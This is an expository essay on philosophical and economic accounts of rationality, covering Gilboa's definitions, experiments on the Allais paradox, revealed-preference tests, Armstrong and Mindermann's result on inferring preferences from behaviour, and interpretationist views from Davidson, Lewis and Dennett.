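| Crop | Wet summer | Dry summer | Expected utility if p = 0.3 | Expected utility if p = 0.6 |
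|---|---|---|---|---|
| f | 10 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| g | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| h | 9 | 3 | 4.8 | 6.6 |

Crop h has the highest expected utility throughout the range. It would be worse than f only if *p* were above 0.75. The farmer can therefore convince her neighbours that h is the best choice, even though they disagree about the weather.

If the seed for h sells out, she has to choose between f and g. The expected utility of f is 10*p*, which is more than g's 4 only when *p* is above 0.4. Some priors favour f and others favour g, so she can't prove that either is right, but she still has to plant one. One cautious method is to compare the worst expected utilities, which are 3 for f and 4 for g, and plant g.

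The 2010 paper shows which axioms lead to this pair of rules. It describes a person by two sets of preferences, those she can justify to others and those she acts on:

- **Both sets** are transitive, so if she ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, she ranks A at least as high as C. An option that does at least as well as another whatever happens is at least as good overall. There is also a technical condition that rules out sudden jumps.
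- **The justifiable preferences** may leave some options unranked, but not when the results of both are independent of the uncertain event. They also satisfy *independence*: if she prefers one option to another, she still prefers it after both are mixed, at the same odds, with any third option.
- **The preferences she acts on** rank every pair of options. They have to satisfy independence only when the third option has the same result whatever happens.
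- **Consistency** links the two sets. If she can justify ranking one option at least as high as another, she acts on that ranking.
- **Caution** also links them. If she can't justify ranking an uncertain option at least as high as a certain one, she does not choose the uncertain one over it.

The main theorem is that a person satisfies all these axioms exactly when a single set of priors and a single utility function represent both sets of preferences, as follows:

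- She can justify ranking f at least as high as g when the expected utility of f is at least as high under *every* prior in the set.
- She acts as if f is at least as good as g when the *lowest* expected utility of f is at least as high as the lowest expected utility of g.

Independence is weaker for the preferences she acts on because people can have good reason to violate it. Suppose one ticket wins if the summer is wet and another wins if it is dry. You know nothing about the weather, so you are indifferent between them. Now suppose a fair coin decides whether you keep the ticket you choose or swap it for a wet-summer ticket. The coin makes no difference if you choose the wet-summer ticket, but if you choose the dry-summer ticket, it gives you a 50% chance of winning whatever the weather, and you may prefer that. Gilboa and colleagues think you need not be embarrassed by this preference.

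Caution is much harder to defend, as they acknowledge. The farmer's neighbour might have the same evidence and utilities but settle on a probability of 0.5. Crop f is then worth 5 to him, and he plants it. He violates Caution, but nobody can prove him wrong, since 0.5 is within the range the evidence allows. Without Caution, the preferences people act on can depend on only some of the priors, or even just one. The two definitions therefore allow the kind of disagreement that permissivists accept, and the worst-case rule follows only if people also find Caution convincing.

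The theorem can't show that they should. Gilboa and colleagues present their axioms as a suggestion and treat it as an empirical question which ones people find convincing. They add that what counts as hard evidence is also ultimately subjective, much like a statistician's choice of significance level. A more sceptical village might accept only that *p* lies between 0.1 and 0.9. The farmer could then no longer convince everyone that h is better than g, because h would be worth only 3.6 if *p* were 0.1.

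### Savage changes his mind

The French economist Maurice Allais devised the best-known test of independence. It consists of two separate choices, with prizes in millions of francs decided by drawing one of 100 lottery tickets.

| Choice | Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Safe | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| First | Risky | 0 | 500 | 100 |
| Second | Safe | 100 | 100 | 0 |
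| Second | Risky | 0 | 500 | 0 |

Many people take the safe option in the first choice, because it makes them rich for certain, and the risky one in the second. No expected-utility maximiser would do this. Let the utility of winning nothing be 0. The first choice then implies that 0.11*u*(100) is greater than 0.10*u*(500), and the second implies the opposite. This pattern violates the *sure-thing principle*, which is closely related to independence. According to the principle, tickets 12–100 should not affect your decision, because they pay the same whichever option you take. Without them, the two choices are identical.

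Leonard Savage, whose axioms include the sure-thing principle, violated it when Allais first showed him such a problem. After thinking it over, he reversed one of his choices and wrote that he had "corrected an error". By Gilboa's definition, his original choices were irrational for him. Allais thought such choices were perfectly reasonable, and someone who agrees with Allais after hearing Savage's argument is also rational by that definition.

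Researchers have since tried to find out how many people react as Savage did. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, describe two early attempts. In 1968 MacCrimmon gave people choices likely to lead them to violate the standard axioms, discussed the violations with them, and let them change their answers. In 1974 Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave people written arguments against their choices and found that few changed their minds. Violating the sure-thing principle remained the most common response to the Allais problem. But their study had only 29 participants, and the money was imaginary.

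Economists later repeated Slovic and Tversky's test with 147 people playing for real money. At first, 87 of them obeyed the principle and 60 violated it. The 60 violators then read Savage's argument for the principle, and 32 of them switched to obeying it. The other 87 read an argument for Allais's position, and 33 of them switched to violating the principle. The number of violators hardly changed, from 60 to 61.

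If these people sincerely changed their minds, then by Gilboa's definition both the 33 who gave up the orthodox answer and the 32 who adopted it had been irrational to answer as they first did. The result also suggests that a single round of persuasion is a poor test, because someone who changes her mind after hearing one side might change it back after hearing the other.

### Choosing a rule first

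Nielsen and Rehbeck worried that people might revise their choices only because an expert had embarrassed them. This is a difficulty for Gilboa, who relies on embarrassment to reveal what people accept, because a person can be embarrassed by an expert's disapproval without believing that she was wrong.

They therefore began by asking which rules people wanted to follow, before anyone had broken one. The 110 participants, mostly students at Ohio State University, considered six axioms, including transitivity and independence. A participant who selected transitivity and then chose lottery A over B and B over C would automatically receive A if the choice between A and C determined her payment. Otherwise she would choose between them herself. Participants also considered the opposite of each axiom, such as a rule that gave them C in this example. On average, about 85% selected each axiom and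 about 10% selected each opposite, so they were not just agreeing to every rule they saw.

Next, the participants chose between lotteries that were likely to lead them to break the axioms. They broke an axiom 30% of the time if they had selected it and 24% of the time if they had not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Finally, they saw each conflict between a rule and their choices, and could drop the rule, change the choices, or leave both as they were. Nielsen and Rehbeck also ran a shorter online version with 500 people, which tested only independence and its opposite.

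| Rule that participants had selected and then broken | Left the conflict | Dropped the rule | Changed choices to fit the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six axioms, laboratory | 37% | 13% | 47% |
| Transitivity, laboratory | 17% | 5% | 66% |
| Independence, laboratory | 47% | 16% | 34% |
| Independence, online | 40% | 24% | 31% |
| Opposite of independence, online | 41% | 22% | 31% |

(In the remaining cases, participants made some other change.)

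In Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment, people were more than three times as likely to change their choices to fit an axiom as to drop the axiom. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that many violations are mistakes by people's own standards. Gilboa wanted researchers to test the common view that transitivity is more basic than independence, and the figures also fit that view. However, the lotteries were not designed to compare axioms, and participants may simply have found independence harder to understand.

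In the online results, however, people who had selected independence and people who had selected its opposite responded to conflicts in almost the same way, although Nielsen and Rehbeck had deliberately made the opposite rule unattractive. So someone who changes a choice to fit a rule has not necessarily been persuaded by a good argument. She may be inattentive or confused, or may just want her answers to match.

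The people who left a conflict unresolved are also hard to classify. They kept their choices after seeing the analysis, which seems to make them rational by Gilboa's test, but they still said they wanted to follow the rule. Some may have left conflicts unresolved because they were tired. In a version of the experiment where deciding without a rule cost $1, participants left 33% of conflicts unresolved at the first opportunity and 65% at the last.

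### The stubborn and the slow

Gilboa raises an objection to his own definition. Two people, A and B, make Allais's choices. A decision theorist explains the independence axiom to them. A understands it and wants to change her answer, but B does not understand it. By Gilboa's definition, A was irrational and B was rational.

He accepts this result. In his view, "rationality" is a word that helps a theorist and a decision maker talk to each other, not "a medal of honor" that professors award to clever people. Since the explanation has no effect on B, a theorist should expect B to make the same choices again.

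Nielsen and Rehbeck's online experiment included a test of whether people stop to check an intuitive but wrong answer. When participants with below-average scores had broken the independence axiom, they changed their choices to fit it 36% of the time and dropped the axiom 17% of the time. Those with above-average scores changed their choices 27% of the time and dropped the axiom 30% of the time. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that the people who give in to an axiom are not always those who understand it best.

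Gilboa's answer is more persuasive when the problem is too hard to solve. If the rules of chess guarantee that every game ends, then either White can force a win, or Black can, or each can force at least a draw. Logic alone determines which of these is true and how to play perfectly, but nobody had a practical way to work this out when Gilboa wrote. Every chess player would be irrational by the standard of economic models in which people know every logical truth. Players are not irrational under Gilboa's definition, because they are not embarrassed by failing to do what nobody can do.

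He contrasts this with framing effects, in which people choose differently when the same options are described in different words. A patient might accept an operation when told that 92% of patients survive it, but refuse it when told that 8% die. Gilboa says that many of his students have made choices like this in class, and that none has tried to defend them. He expects framing effects to become less common when people are taught about them, whereas teaching someone the theorem about chess will not make her play perfectly.

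Gilboa's answer is weaker for people who could understand the argument but refuse to listen. A gambler may insist that his luck is about to turn and dismiss every explanation of probability. By Gilboa's definition he is rational, although he wants to make money and is reliably losing it. Lecturing him may indeed be pointless, as the definition implies. But when his friends call him irrational, they mean that he is making a mistake, and his refusal to listen does not show that he isn't. Gilboa could reply that the gambler would be embarrassed if he paid attention, and so is irrational after all. But that would judge him by the reaction of someone more reasonable instead of his own, and an observer would have to decide what counts as reasonable.

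### Who has to be convinced?

Intersubjective rationality has a similar problem, because it also depends on the audience. Gilboa's test for smoking is to pick someone at random from our society, show her all the evidence and reasoning, and see whether she agrees that a person who wants a long life should not smoke. The result depends on how well people in that society understand statistics, and perhaps on who does the explaining. The same choice could be intersubjectively rational in a town full of doctors but not in a neighboring town, even if smoking is equally dangerous in both.

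Gilboa accepts that the definition depends on culture and context, and he regards this as an advantage because anyone who wants to change a society needs to know which arguments its members will accept. He compares his idea with the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's account of rationality, which also involves convincing others. Gilboa's version is less demanding because it does not require a democratic society or free speech, and people may accept an axiom such as transitivity without further reason. His definition is useful for predicting what a society will accept, but a society that punishes dissent may accept many bad arguments.

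Requiring a proof would make the audience less important. Gilboa and colleagues suggest thinking of "being able to convince" as "having a proof", which may use accepted facts, logic, statistics and the axioms of decision theory. A proof that smoking shortens lives remains valid even if the listener can't follow it. But then B would no longer count as rational just because he can't follow the argument, since a proof against his choices would still exist. Gilboa and colleagues do not go that far. They say that someone who cannot reason about mixtures of options may violate some of their axioms and still be subjectively rational. Even if a proof were strictly required, people would still have to decide which axioms it may start from.

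Gilboa's test also requires a conversation. In 2010 he thought the test might be hard to apply to organisations, animals or computer programs. By 2014 he allowed that the decision maker could be an organisation or a program, as long as we can converse with it and it can express embarrassment. If expressing embarrassment were enough, a program that apologised at every objection would count as irrational whatever it chose. Animals can't take part in such a conversation, so we can only use their behaviour to judge whether they choose rationally.

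## Can behaviour alone show whether an agent is rational?

Economists have long judged choices without talking to the person who makes them. If a shopper buys one basket of goods when another would have cost the same or less, economists infer that she likes the first at least as much. If the other basket was cheaper, they infer that she likes the first strictly more, since she could have bought the cheaper one and had money left for something extra. They call this *revealed preference*, and it lets them look for incoherence in purchase records.

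### Two trips to the market

*On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index* (Echenique, 2021) illustrates this with an example, given here with the quantities multiplied by ten. A shopper spends $10 a week on apples and pears. In week 1, apples cost 50 cents and pears cost $1, and she buys 4 apples and 8 pears. In week 2, the prices are swapped, and she buys 10 apples.

| Basket | Cost in week 1 | Cost in week 2 |
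|---|---|---|
| 4 apples and 8 pears (bought in week 1) | $10 | $8 |
| 10 apples (bought in week 2) | $5 | $10 |

In week 1 she could have bought the ten apples for half of what she spent, so she seems to prefer the mixed basket. In week 2 she could have bought the mixed basket for $8, so she seems to prefer the apples.

The *generalised axiom of revealed preference*, or GARP, forbids cycles like this of any length. Suppose a shopper's choices reveal that she likes basket 1 at least as much as basket 2, basket 2 at least as much as basket 3, and so on up to basket K. GARP requires that basket 1 cost at least as much as basket K when she bought basket K. Anyone who maximises a utility function on which more is better will satisfy GARP, because a violation would mean that basket 1 had a higher utility than itself.

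The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that the converse is also true. If a finite list of purchases satisfies GARP, some utility function on which more is better explains all of them. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, give a proof. The hard part is to show that GARP guarantees a number uₜ and a positive number λₜ for each week t, such that for every pair of weeks s and t:

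uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ × (cost of basket s in week t − amount spent in week t)

We can define the utility of any basket x as the lowest value, across all weeks t, of uₜ + λₜ × (cost of x in week t − amount spent in week t). The inequalities ensure that the basket she bought in week t has a utility of exactly uₜ. Any other basket she could have afforded that week cost no more than she spent, so the bracket is zero or negative and the basket's utility is at most uₜ. So in every week, no basket she could have afforded had a higher utility than the one she bought.

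No such numbers exist for the shopper with the apples. They would have to satisfy u₂ ≤ u₁ − 5λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ − 2λ₂, which would make each of u₁ and u₂ smaller than the other.

Afriat also proposed an index of how badly a shopper fails. We multiply each week's spending by a number *e* between 0 and 1, and compare a purchase only with baskets that cost no more than this reduced amount. In week 1 the ten apples cost $5, so the comparison counts as long as *e* is at least 0.5. In week 2 the mixed basket cost $8, so *e* must be at least 0.8. The cycle disappears as soon as *e* falls below 0.8, so the shopper's efficiency index is 0.8. Shoppers who satisfy GARP score 1, but so do some who violate it, as Andrews (2026) points out in *Revealed Rationality*. If the mixed basket had cost exactly $10 in week 2, the slightest reduction would have removed the cycle, and this shopper would have scored 1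 too.

Many economists read a score of 0.8 as wasting 20% of one's income. Echenique objects that if the shopper had bought the same two baskets in the opposite weeks, she would have spent $13 instead of $20, a saving of 35%. Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index*, give a more careful reading. For some utility function, she never overspent by much more than 20% for the utility she got, and for every well-behaved one, she overspent by almost 20% or more at least once. But the index still doesn't measure how often someone is incoherent. Echenique describes two shoppers who both score 0.8, though one follows the same preferences nine times out of ten and the other switches between two sets of preferences every time.

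### What a pass leaves open

Many utility functions usually fit the same purchases. Andrews notes that once an agent has passed GARP, no further test of the same data could show that it is irrational in this sense, but what it is maximising could still be terrible. A pass also means little if the shopper could not have failed. If prices stay the same in week 2 and she has more money, no purchase that spends her whole budget can violate GARP.

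A buyer's choices can satisfy the Generalised Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) even if she has no preferences. Suppose a man always spends half his money on apples and half on pears, purely out of habit. He buys exactly what someone maximising the number of apples times the number of pears would buy, so his purchases satisfy GARP whatever the prices. Consistent purchases are evidence of structural rationality, but they do not constitute it.

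The test also depends on the assumption that shoppers want more. Dziewulski and colleagues point out that without an assumption like this, every possible list of purchases passes, including that of the shopper with the apples, because someone who is indifferent between all baskets might buy anything.

### Was it really the same choice?

Failing the test also does not prove that someone is incoherent. Suppose the shopper's nephews, who eat no fruit except apples, stayed with her in week 2. An apple that week was worth more to her than an apple the week before. If we count them as different goods, the violation disappears.

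The economist Amartya Sen (1993) argues in *Internal Consistency of Choice* that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the person's objectives, values or norms. Mamou (2018) recounts one of Sen's examples in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*. A friend offers you a choice of two desserts and will eat the other herself. You take a big apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple. But when offered the big apple and the small one, you politely take the small one. Your choices form a cycle, even though you are choosing reasonably.

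We can remove the cycle by treating "the big apple, leaving my friend the small one" as a separate outcome. Broome saw that this remedy is too powerful. In *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, Filipović (2024) gives the example of Herb, who wants only the highest return on his investments. He chooses Fiat shares over Renault, Renault over Volkswagen, and Volkswagen over Fiat, because he hates the idea of buying certain shares when certain others are on offer. If "Fiat when I could have had Renault" and "Fiat when I could have had Volkswagen" are different outcomes, Herb has no cycle either, and the same method removes any other cycle.

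Broome, like Gustafsson on the money pump, distinguishes two outcomes only when it would be rational to prefer one to the other. Dreier would instead ask whether the person cares about the difference. For example, you might say you would like the big apple much less if taking it left your friend with the small one. But answering that question can involve comparing options that nobody could ever offer you, so the answer may never show up in your choices.

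Filipović thinks all these attempts fail. If feeling silly about an option is enough to make it a different outcome, it is hard to explain why Herb's hatred is not enough. Filipović suggests we stop redescribing outcomes and accept that the rule against cycles applies only to some kinds of choice. That could explain why Herb is irrational and the polite guest is not, but an observer would still have to decide which kind of choice each of them was making, and couldn't tell from the choices alone.

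### Any goals fit any behaviour

Both problems arise because the observer has to assume something about what people want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show what happens when the observer assumes nothing about this or about how well people pursue it. They were interested in machines that learn what people want by watching them. Their argument uses three terms:

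- A *policy*, π, is what the agent does in each situation.
- A *reward function*, R, is what the agent values. It gives each action in each situation a number from −1 to 1.
- A *planner*, p, is the procedure that turns what the agent values into what it does. All the agent's skill, biases and mistakes belong to the planner.

A planner p and a reward function R fit the agent's behaviour if p(R) = π, where π is the agent's policy. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the whole policy, including what the agent would do in situations that never arise, so watching the agent for longer would add no information.

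Their first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. To prove it, let p be the planner that produces π for every reward function. Then p(R) = π.

Suppose a woman in a café chooses coffee over tea. At least three readings fit.

| Reading | Reward for coffee | Reward for tea | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| She loves coffee and pursues it perfectly | 1 | 0 | Choose the highest reward |
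| She hates coffee and is perfectly mistaken | −1 | 0 | Choose the lowest reward |
| She has no preference and acts by fixed habit | 0 | 0 | Choose coffee, whatever the rewards |

These readings can also fit everything else she does. If she drinks tea in the evening, the first gives tea a reward of 1 in the evening, the second gives it −1, and the third adds another habit. But they differ completely on how rational she is. She always does what is best by her own standard on the first reading and what is worst on the second. On the third, nothing she could do would be better or worse by her own standard.

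Asking a woman what she wants doesn't help show whether she is rational, because her answer is also behaviour. If she always does the opposite of what would serve her, she might well say she loves coffee when she hates it. Gilboa's test, which depends on whether she is embarrassed by her choices, has the same weakness because expressing embarrassment is also behaviour.

The difference matters to anyone who wants to help her. A waiter who accepts the first reading will bring her coffee, while one who accepts the second will keep it away from her. Armstrong and Mindermann borrow a result about a helper's *regret*, which is the most reward it could have obtained minus the reward it did obtain. If the helper can't rule out any reward function, then whatever it does, its regret on at least one of them will be at least half the largest possible regret.

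### Would the simplest explanation be the right one?

The perfectly mistaken coffee hater seems absurd. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that we cannot reject this explanation by preferring simpler ones, which is how scientists usually reject the many absurd theories that fit their data.

They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. If a planner and reward function fit the woman's behaviour, applying the planner to the reward function generates her policy, so no explanation that fits can be much simpler than the policy itself. Each reading in the table needs only the policy and a few extra instructions, such as "give a reward of 1 to whatever the policy does, then choose the highest reward". All three are therefore about as simple as any explanation that fits her behaviour can be.

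Preferring simpler explanations also barely helps to distinguish what someone wants from the exact opposite. If we reverse the sign of every reward in any sensible account of a person, and have the planner reverse the signs back before it chooses, the behaviour stays the same and the program is only slightly longer. A common rule halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit of program. If the reversal took two extra bits, the odds would be only 4 to 1 in favour of the original account, which leaves a 20% chance that the person wants the opposite of what she seems to want.

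Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible account is considerably more complex than the readings in the table. It has to specify which of a person's choices are mistakes and how serious they are. For example, one experiment found that people would pay different amounts for goods such as chocolate after thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers. The account has to treat the influence of those digits as a bias, but not the influence of how good the chocolate tastes. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the policy does not contain this information, and that people's judgements about it vary between cultures and even with the order of the questions.

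This argument has a gap, because the sensible account could be very complex and still be the shortest way to generate the policy. If people's brains contain something like goals and a procedure for pursuing them, the shortest program for their behaviour might work the same way, and the readings in the table would then be slightly longer. The argument may also prove too much. We could "explain" the history of the universe with a law that lists everything that happens, yet few people conclude that simplicity is no guide to the laws of physics. So it remains uncertain whether the habit reading is simpler than the sensible account. The problem of reversed signs is more secure, because it requires only that reversing the signs add little to the program's length.

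Which account of an agent's behaviour is simplest depends on the programming language used to write it. We could invent a language in which the single symbol "0" stands for the sensible account and every rival takes millions of symbols. For any two languages, there is a limit to how much their measures of complexity can differ, but some pairs have a limit as large as we like. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their claims to "reasonable" languages, in which basic operations such as reversing a sign are short. They admit that defining "reasonable" is an open problem. Choosing a language because it makes the sensible account short would not help, since we would already need to know which account was sensible.

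### What people assume about one another

People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann observe that their theorem applies to human observers as much as to machines. They conclude that people must share *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about what an agent values or how well it reasons that no one can derive from observing its behaviour.

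Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, give examples of assumptions we make about other people. Someone who is red in the face and shouting insults at you is probably angry, and this is not a good thing. Moral values are more important than tastes. We should disregard a person's unconscious prejudices when working out what they really want. A machine that learned only from behaviour would not have even the first of these assumptions, which seems too obvious to state.

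People do seem to share assumptions, but that doesn't show that the assumptions are true. Natural selection could have given everyone the same way of reading other people because it helped them cooperate, as Street argues about values in general. People can also draw on their own experience of wanting things and making mistakes, which the theorem leaves out. But using that experience to understand a stranger requires also assuming that the stranger is like them.

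### Learning from people who make mistakes

Later research makes such assumptions explicitly. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated agents with known biases, such as short-sightedness and excessive optimism, and tested how well a program could infer their reward functions. When the program knew the bias, irrational behaviour was often more informative than rational behaviour. In one test, a simulated driver had to merge between two cars. Drivers who planned far ahead behaved in much the same way however much they cared about speed. Short-sighted drivers merged if they cared little about speed, but went off the road to overtake if they cared a lot. Watching the most short-sighted drivers supplied about half of the information needed to identify the right reward function out of four, while watching the far-sighted drivers supplied almost none.

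The results were much worse when the program was built on the wrong model of the bias. A common assumption is that people usually choose the better option but make random errors, more often when little is at stake. When Chan and colleagues applied this assumption to agents with systematic biases, the program could do worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its initial guess. It often did better with a model that had the right kind of bias, even if the exact strength was unknown.

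Chan and colleagues used simulations partly because nobody has direct access to a real person's reward function. To check a program's guesses against real people, the experimenters would first have to work out what those people wanted, which would itself require assumptions.

A simulation by Gorman and Armstrong illustrates the difficulty unusually clearly. A program recommends one video a day to each user. The chance that the user watches it to the end is:

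e^(−a² − b²)

Here *a* is the distance between the video and the user's preferences, and *b* is the distance between the video's tricks, such as cliffhangers, and the user's weakness for them. A program that knew both and chose the video the user was most likely to finish got them to finish it about 77% of the time, but left users worse off than if they had done something else. A program that chose the video the user would most prefer got them to finish it only about 46% of the time, but left users better off. Yet *a* and *b* play the same role in the formula. If we swapped the labels "preference" and "weakness", every user would behave as before, and only our judgement of which program served them would change. The difference in welfare came from the researchers' decision to count *a* but not *b*.

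Research from 2026 still depends on assumptions of this kind. Many developers train AI systems on people's judgements about which of two outputs is better, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, note that this method requires a model of how people's preferences arise from reward functions that nobody can observe. They studied whether people can be influenced to express preferences that fit the model better, rather than looking for a better model. The influence must change what people express without changing what they want, and people's answers alone can't confirm that it does.

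Assuming coherence can be useful when the aim is only prediction. Andrews reports that Victor Aguiar and Nail Kashaev (2026) trained a forecasting model on artificial purchases that satisfied GARP, and that it became much better at predicting what consumers would buy. But all three readings of the woman in the café lead to the same predictions, so a program could predict her behaviour perfectly without giving us a reason to prefer any one reading.

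### From "nobody can tell" to "there is no fact"

We can't tell from the woman's behaviour alone whether there is a fact about what she wants, or therefore about whether she is rational. Suppose I tell you that two numbers add up to 12. You can't work out what they are. There is a right answer if I was thinking of 5 and 7, but not if I just wrote down 12 without thinking of any two numbers. The total is the same in both cases, so you can't use it to tell whether there is a right answer.

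The theorem likewise shows that a policy does not reveal a planner and a reward function, but it does not show whether the agent has them. A programmer could build a drinks robot that stores a score for each drink and serves itself the one with the highest score. Another could build a robot that has no scores, only a list of what to do in each situation. The two robots could behave identically, so an observer who saw only their choices could not tell that they work differently.

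The theorem implies that there is no fact of the matter only if we add another premise, such as that having a goal is nothing more than behaving in certain ways. If that is true, the two robots have the same goals, or neither has any, and the observer has missed nothing. Interpretationists accept a more sophisticated premise, that having beliefs and goals consists in being interpretable as having them. Someone who rejects all such premises can accept Armstrong and Mindermann's proof and still believe that the woman really loves coffee. But the proof doesn't support that belief, because being unable to detect something is no reason to think it exists.

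### Looking inside

Armstrong and Mindermann discuss what we could learn by looking inside an agent. In their example, Alice is playing poker with Bob and has a very strong hand, a full house of kings and tens. Bob can beat her only if he holds a pair of tens, but he has been playing very confidently. She stays in. She might want to win his money, or she might want Bob and hope to flatter him by losing. The reward functions for these two motives are exact opposites in this situation.

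Suppose we could read the procedure Alice follows. In one procedure, she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and stays in if it is above 50%. In another, she estimates it from Bob's behaviour and stays in if it is *below* 50%. Both lead to the same decision, but she seems to want money if she follows the first and to want to lose if she follows the second.

This works only if the quantity labelled "chance of winning" is Alice's estimate of her chance of winning. A programmer could give that label to any quantity, and quantities in a brain have no labels at all. We could test the label by changing Alice's cards or Bob's manner and checking whether the quantity changes as an estimate should. That would be good evidence, but it would rely on a view about what makes something an estimate.

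Experiments that change an agent's internal states could also rule out some interpretations of the woman's behaviour in the café. Suppose researchers found two quantities in her brain that seemed to represent her rewards for the drinks, 1 for coffee and 0 for tea, and raised the tea value to 2. If she then chose tea, she would not be following a fixed habit that ignores these quantities. Her ordinary behaviour could not have shown this, because it does not reveal what she would do if her rewards were different.

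But the experiment would not rule out the perfectly mistaken coffee hater. We could say that the quantities measure how much she *dislikes* each drink and that she always chooses the one she dislikes most. Raising the number for tea would then make her dislike tea more, and she would choose it for that reason. The two readings describe every mechanism in her brain in the same way and differ only in whether a high number means liking or disliking.

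We could rule out the coffee hater by holding that a state is a desire for coffee if it reliably steers someone towards coffee and would steer her elsewhere if it changed. But we would then be relying on a view about what desires are, not on a new finding about her brain. The view also doesn't hold in every case. A smoker who is trying to quit has a state that reliably steers him towards cigarettes, and he may truthfully say that he doesn't want one.

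## Do an agent's beliefs and goals depend on an interpreter?

The woman in the café chose sensibly if she wanted coffee and badly if she hated it. We judge a choice against the agent's beliefs and goals, so if these depend on an interpreter, the verdict may depend on one too.

Interpretationists hold that having beliefs and goals consists in being interpretable as having them. On this view, the woman may want coffee even if nobody ever wonders what she wants, just as a sugar lump is soluble even if nobody ever puts it in water. But if two equally good interpretations of her disagreed, an interpretationist would say that no further fact makes either of them right.

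### Davidson on finding people rational

The philosopher Donald Davidson argued that we can't attribute beliefs to people without finding them largely rational. Marcia Cavell explains why in her introduction to Davidson's *Problems of Rationality* (2004). A belief has its content only because of its place in a network of other beliefs and desires, and an interpreter can make sense of the network only by matching it, more or less, to her own norms of rationality. Suppose a patient says that his surgeon will operate on Monday, but also that surgeons are a kind of weather and that Monday is a town. You would doubt that he has any belief about an operation, even a foolish one.

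If Davidson is right, nobody could be irrational all the time, because an interpreter would have no grounds for attributing any beliefs or desires to such a person. So he would presumably reject the example of the perfectly mistaken coffee hater, since her supposed hatred of coffee never gives her a reason for anything she does.

People still do irrational things, and in *Incoherence and Irrationality* Davidson focuses on those who act, think or feel contrary to their own idea of what is reasonable. He says one might be tempted to call this objective irrationality. He sets aside cases in which we call people irrational because we disagree with them about facts or norms. Suppose a man decides that, all things considered, he should have an operation, and then skips the appointment. An observer who thinks the operation unwise can still see that the man has failed by his own standard.

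Davidson explains such cases by dividing the mind into partly independent groups of beliefs and desires. The man's fear can cause him to miss the appointment even though he does not consider it a good enough reason to do so. Similarly, a person can hold two contradictory beliefs by keeping them apart, which is different from believing a single contradiction.

According to Cavell, Davidson holds that an interpreter can rely on her own norms to find out what other people think without making a subjective judgement. Relying on them would make the judgement subjective only if we had some other concept of what beliefs and desires are "really" like, and he argues that we do not. A realist will say that we do, because beliefs and desires are states inside a person that an interpreter can get right or wrong.

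### Lewis on the constraints

In *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis (1974) imagines that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl, including how he would move in situations that never arise, but nothing about what he believes, wants or means. Lewis asks how the physical facts make it true that Karl has certain beliefs and desires, not how anyone could find out what they are.

His answer is that common sense contains a rough theory of persons, and that Karl's beliefs and desires are whatever fits that theory well enough. Lewis lists six principles. Four of them concern language, such as the principle that what Karl says should normally match what he believes. The other two apply even to someone who never speaks:

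- **Charity.** Karl should believe and want roughly what we would in his place. Some shared way of learning from evidence should lead to our beliefs from our evidence and to his beliefs from his. Some shared set of basic values should likewise account for his desires and ours. The match need only be approximate, since Karl's upbringing may have taught him to like raw eel.
- **Rationalization.** What Karl does should have the highest expected utility, or be tied for the highest, given the beliefs and desires we attribute to him.

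Rationalization rules out the reading on which the woman hates coffee, because she would then have chosen the option she liked least. It does not rule out the reading on which she has no preferences and drinks coffee out of habit, because every option is then tied for best. Charity counts against that reading, since people who drink coffee every morning usually like it. Armstrong and Mindermann would classify both principles as normative assumptions, which can't be learned from observing behaviour. Lewis would reply that the principles help to define what beliefs and desires are, so they are not guesses about Karl.

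Lewis accepts that there may be no single right interpretation when none fits perfectly, as with the confused desires of a compulsive thief. But he refuses to believe that two quite different interpretations could both fit perfectly. He says that proof that they could would show only that we had not yet found all the constraints. He calls this a credo, and it is hard to see what could count against it.

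### Dennett on patterns

We take what the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls the *intentional stance* when we predict what something will do by assuming that it has beliefs and desires and acts rationally on them. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) argues that this strategy picks out something real. His first example is a picture with ten rows of ninety dots, alternating ten black and ten white, with some dots printed wrongly. Describing the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits, but stating the rule and listing the exceptions usually takes fewer. Naming one dot out of 900 takes about 10 bits, so nine wrong dots would add only about 90 bits. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, whether or not anyone has thought of it.

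He then turns to the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. If exactly two of a cell's eight neighbours are on, it stays as it is. If exactly three are on, it will be on at the next step, and otherwise it will be off. A large enough arrangement of cells can work as a computer, so it can play chess. By one estimate, a computer of this kind that can also copy itself would need about 10¹³ cells. An observer could predict the chess game by applying the rule to trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps. Someone who guessed that the cells were playing chess could predict the next move in her head, with a small risk of error, by asking which move would be best. The pattern is there whether or not anyone notices it, but only an observer who assumes that the player is trying to win will find it.

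Dennett thinks the same behaviour can contain more than one such pattern. Suppose Brown and Jones each have a system for predicting what Ella will do. The systems sometimes disagree, even on serious matters, but over the years both do well, and neither man can improve his system by studying the other's successes. Dennett holds that there need be no deeper fact about which system describes Ella's real beliefs. It would be up to the observer to choose between them on practical grounds.

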